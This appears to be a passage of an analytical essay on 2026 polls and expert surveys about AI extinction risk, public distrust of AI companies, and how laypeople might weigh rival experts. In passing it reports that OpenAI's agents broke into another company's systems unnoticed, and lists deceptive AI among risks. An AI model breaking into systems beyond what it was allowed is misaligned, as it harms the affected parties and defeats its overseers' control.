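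Yet few people treat AI as an urgent political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In the survey, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not list AI, and about 2 percent expected extinction and listed it. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction listed AI, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who did.

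The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter might leave AI off a list of two priorities because she doubts that politicians can do much about it, or because she cannot pay her rent. But if a quarter of the electorate had carefully concluded that AI would probably kill everyone, more of them would likely have made it a priority. Some were probably expressing unease rather than giving a considered estimate.

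### How the wording changes the result

Polls on whether AI is good or bad produce very different figures, partly because their questions and answer options differ. The table compares the Quinnipiac and Gallup results with three others, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (2026), which describes a poll by HarrisX.

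| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Effect on people's daily lives | 53% | 34% | 13% gave no opinion |
| Gallup | Harm or good to society | 39% | 9% | 52% said equal |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Impact on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 32% said equal |
| Reuters, September | Present impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% unsure or no answer |
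| HarrisX, from Barrab, July | General view of AI | 36% | 56% | 8% |

Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Quinnipiac offered no such option. The two results would match exactly if Gallup's 52 percent consisted of 14 percent of all respondents who leaned towards harm, 25 percent who leaned towards good and 13 percent who would have given no opinion. This split is only an illustration, because the questions also differ in other ways, but it shows that the two polls could describe the same public.

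The HarrisX result is harder to reconcile with the others. HarrisX asked whether voters had a favourable view of AI. Someone thinking of a chatbot she enjoys using could say yes and still tell another pollster that AI will do more harm than good. In the same HarrisX poll, 72 percent agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. HarrisX also interviewed registered voters instead of all adults, and did so before the warnings of September. That timing probably does not explain the difference, because Quinnipiac's result was already negative in March.

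Wording matters just as much for questions about extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can honestly say she is very concerned, because the loss would be so great. The 73 percent who are concerned about human survival therefore do not necessarily all expect a catastrophe. The Argument's figure of 27 percent is a better guide to how many people expect one.

### Whether fear of superintelligence causes the distrust

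Public pessimism about AI barely changed during the warnings of 2026, which suggests that fear of superintelligence is not driving it. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September.

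The large increase came earlier, from 44 percent in April 2025. Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, so worry about jobs may explain the increase better than worry about superintelligence. This evidence is limited, because someone who fears extinction in 2040 might not expect AI to harm her daily life before then, and good news about AI may have offset the warnings.

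Differences between groups also suggest that worry about AI and distrust of its answers have different causes. In the March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, yet almost the same share of each, 28 and 29 percent, hardly ever trusted its information. Quinnipiac also sorted people by how much they felt they knew about AI:

| Knowledge of AI | Very concerned about AI | Hardly ever trust its information |
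|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 25% |
| A good amount | 39% | 20% |
| Just some | 35% | 25% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 44% |

In the poll, people who felt they knew the most about AI were the most concerned about it, but those who felt they knew the least were the most distrustful of what it told them. If concern were the main cause of that distrust, the more concerned groups should also be more distrustful. Concern might still increase distrust within each group, and it might affect trust in companies more than trust in AI's answers. The poll also asked about concern in general, which includes concern about jobs and privacy as well as superintelligence.

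Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asking them to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Students who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive averaged 3.55, compared with 3.02 for those who thought it was both good and bad, which fits the idea that worry about AI reduces trust in chatbots. But only ten students thought the effect was mainly negative, and they averaged 3.10, about the same as the mixed group. The strongest predictor of trust was how expert the students thought ChatGPT was.

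A correlation like this has at least three possible explanations. A gloomy view of AI's effects might make students trust ChatGPT less, or bad experiences with ChatGPT might make them gloomier about AI. Something else, such as a general enthusiasm for new technology, might affect both. Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than others did, and Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that using it may build trust, or that people who already trust it may use it more.

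Distrust could also cause the fear. Someone who already thinks technology executives are reckless will find it easy to believe that they could lose control of a superintelligent machine. One of the Edinburgh students reasoned this way when she asked how anyone could trust an AI made by humans if humans could not be trusted to do the right thing.

An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could distinguish between these explanations if it measured trust as well as worry. So far, there is only weak evidence that fear of superintelligence causes much of the public's distrust. Much of that distrust may have other grounds and could persist even if the fear turned out to be baseless.

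### What experts estimate

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey, published in 2025, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

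Some researchers think the survey exaggerated the danger. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they worded the question in three ways and got a median of 5 or 10 percent each time. This shows the result does not depend on one wording, but it does not answer van Erven's objection, since all three versions could have invited the same speculation. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced a lot since then.

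Another survey appears to contradict this one. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline misstates this result, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

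*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of expert opinion. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to lead to catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24. It was highest, at 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts judged that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce that figure to about 12 percent.

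These figures are alarming, but "catastrophe" was defined broadly. It included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive and which AI could cause without being superintelligent. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues, and that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

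Individual researchers in the industry have given much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Reuters. Klainerman (2026) mentions two other estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures are hard to compare because each covers a different period or depends on different assumptions.

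### When a layperson may rely on experts

Most people reasonably rely on specialists for what they know about medicine or the climate, even though they cannot check the specialists' work. Deciding whom to believe is harder when the specialists disagree. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record.

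Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so the nearest substitute is a good record on other questions. Superforecasters have been unusually accurate about events such as elections and wars. Kauk notes that they differ from specialists about existential risk by roughly a factor of ten, and the superforecasters tend to give the lower estimates. They are better at forecasting, but the specialists know more about AI, and it is not obvious which matters more for an unprecedented event.

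Agreement among experts also means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Kauk gives an extreme example. He put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models had probably learned from the same published human estimates, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than similar agreement among 241 human experts would be. Someone who asks several chatbots how dangerous AI is could wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

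Human experts are more independent than that, though they also read each other's work and often belong to the same circles. Their estimates vary too widely for a layperson to adopt any one figure. She can still reasonably take the danger seriously, since half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put it at 5 percent or more. To dismiss it entirely, she would need a reason to think that the most sceptical researchers were right.

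The same survey gives her no good reason to think that extinction is *likely*, since most of the researchers put the chance far below 50 percent. The 27 percent in The Argument's poll and the 17 percent in Politico's who think it almost certain are therefore siding with a minority of experts, and they need a reason beyond the fact that experts are worried. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge. Five put the chance of collapse at 5 percent or more, including one who puts it at 70 percent, and the other five put it near zero. A driver could reasonably demand that the city close the bridge for tests, but she would have no basis for telling her neighbours it was about to fall.

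AI researchers are also not experts on everything the danger depends on. Whether humanity loses control depends partly on how companies compete, what governments do and how voters react. A computer scientist may know no more about these than a historian or a civil servant.

### Reasons for discounting the warnings

Some critics argue that advertising, films or a habit of seeing minds in machines would make people afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If it succeeds, it shows that people have no good reason to believe AI is dangerous, but the belief could still be true.

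Some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. In the Politico poll, 26 percent of Americans thought that AI leaders' warnings about human extinction were marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed them. The companies do have a commercial motive, which is a good reason not to accept an executive's warning on his word alone. But many people who give warnings have nothing to sell. Reuters reports that a researcher at Anthropic left his job in September because he was concerned about an existential threat. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

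Someone who thinks that AI executives habitually lie cannot also base her fear of AI mainly on what they say. She can rely instead on researchers outside the companies. She can also treat executives' warnings like a confession, which people usually believe even from someone they distrust because it harms the person who makes it. That works only if the warning is against the company's interest, and a warning that also serves as advertising may not be.

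Films supply much of the imagery for fear of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to "Terminator", in which robots "came back and killed everybody", but his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A film can help people picture a danger they believe in for other reasons. People whose belief rests on the judgment of AI researchers, rather than on a film, would worry less if most of those researchers announced that the danger had passed.

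Films can also distort a fear that has some basis. A robot army is easier to imagine than the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so people may prepare for the wrong danger.

People also readily attribute motives to machines. Someone who fears AI because he thinks a chatbot resents its makers has a bad reason. But the resource-seeking argument doesn't depend on such motives, and neither do the fears of the 52 percent of Americans who worry more about what people will do with AI.

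### Reasons for discounting the reassurance

Reassurance can serve commercial interests too, and often more directly. A company that persuades legislators that superintelligence is a fantasy may avoid expensive rules. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, examined this possibility in a 2018 paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. He compared it to how the tobacco industry delayed regulation by keeping the public unsure whether cigarettes were safe, without having to prove that they were.

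Baum thought the same strategy would probably work well for AI, because the subject is inherently uncertain and companies could promote the views of the many honest sceptics instead of inventing doubts. In 2018 he judged that most scepticism about superintelligence was part of an honest intellectual debate.

His account is therefore a reason to ask who is paying to spread a reassuring claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. The strength of Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion, for example, depends on his arguments, not on whether a lobbyist quotes them. The same applies to warnings. Dismissing every view that benefits some company would leave almost none to consider.

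Political loyalty can distort opinion even without corporate money. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The figures are now 61 percent and 44 percent. Both groups could follow the same developments in AI, so politics has probably influenced at least one of them.

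Conservatives may be discounting the evidence because President Trump has dismissed warnings of existential risk, or liberals may have become more worried partly in response to his dismissals. The figures do not show which. The political divide is still smaller than on many other issues. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

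A layperson who ignores everyone with a financial or political interest is left mainly with academics and independent researchers, who also disagree with one another. She can then either remain uncertain or examine the arguments herself.

### How hearing the arguments changes minds

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how it affected 89 people who answered the same questions before and afterwards.

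The audience was already very worried before the talk. Its median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. After the talk, the audience's median rose to about 70 percent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

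People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates, so a different starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates shifted more. The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew. But they were also the least able to think of objections the speakers had missed, and a persuasive talk on the other side might have moved them just as far in the opposite direction. They also became much more confident in their estimates. That would be reasonable if they had heard all the important arguments, but few people can do that in an hour.

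Readers cannot tell learning from persuasion in this study, because it had no comparison group that heard a sceptic or heard no talk. The participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it afterwards. When answering, they also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Only ten people called themselves experts, and two of them changed their answer. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed its effects. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

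The results suggest caution about polls. One evening changed the estimates of newcomers with a little familiarity with the subject by an average of a dozen percentage points, so many of the opinions pollsters record are probably not firmly held.

### Grounds for distrusting the people in charge

Experts' estimates of the danger are not evidence about whether the leaders of AI companies are honest or careful. Ordinary people can judge the leaders' conduct more easily than a theory of self-improvement, because it takes less technical knowledge. Anyone can understand that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and that, as Reuters reports, neither company knew about it at first.

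The public also directs its distrust at people who have a duty to deal with AI's risks. Experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to those risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing them. The 73 percent of Americans who said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm were therefore criticising those companies for something that is largely their responsibility.

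There are therefore good grounds for distrust, but it is less clear how many people base their distrust on them. In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, which suggests that many people know something about the subject. But someone who has no trust in AI executives because she has read about the break-ins would give a pollster the same answer as someone who has none because he dislikes billionaires.

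Quinnipiac's question also makes it hard to judge the public's distrust precisely, because it asked about the leaders of AI companies as a group, although some companies have disclosed more and made more specific commitments than others. The 45 percent who have no trust at all in any of these leaders would need evidence about each one to justify that view. The 86 percent who want companies to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows, need much less evidence, because people can want companies checked without having decided that anyone is lying.
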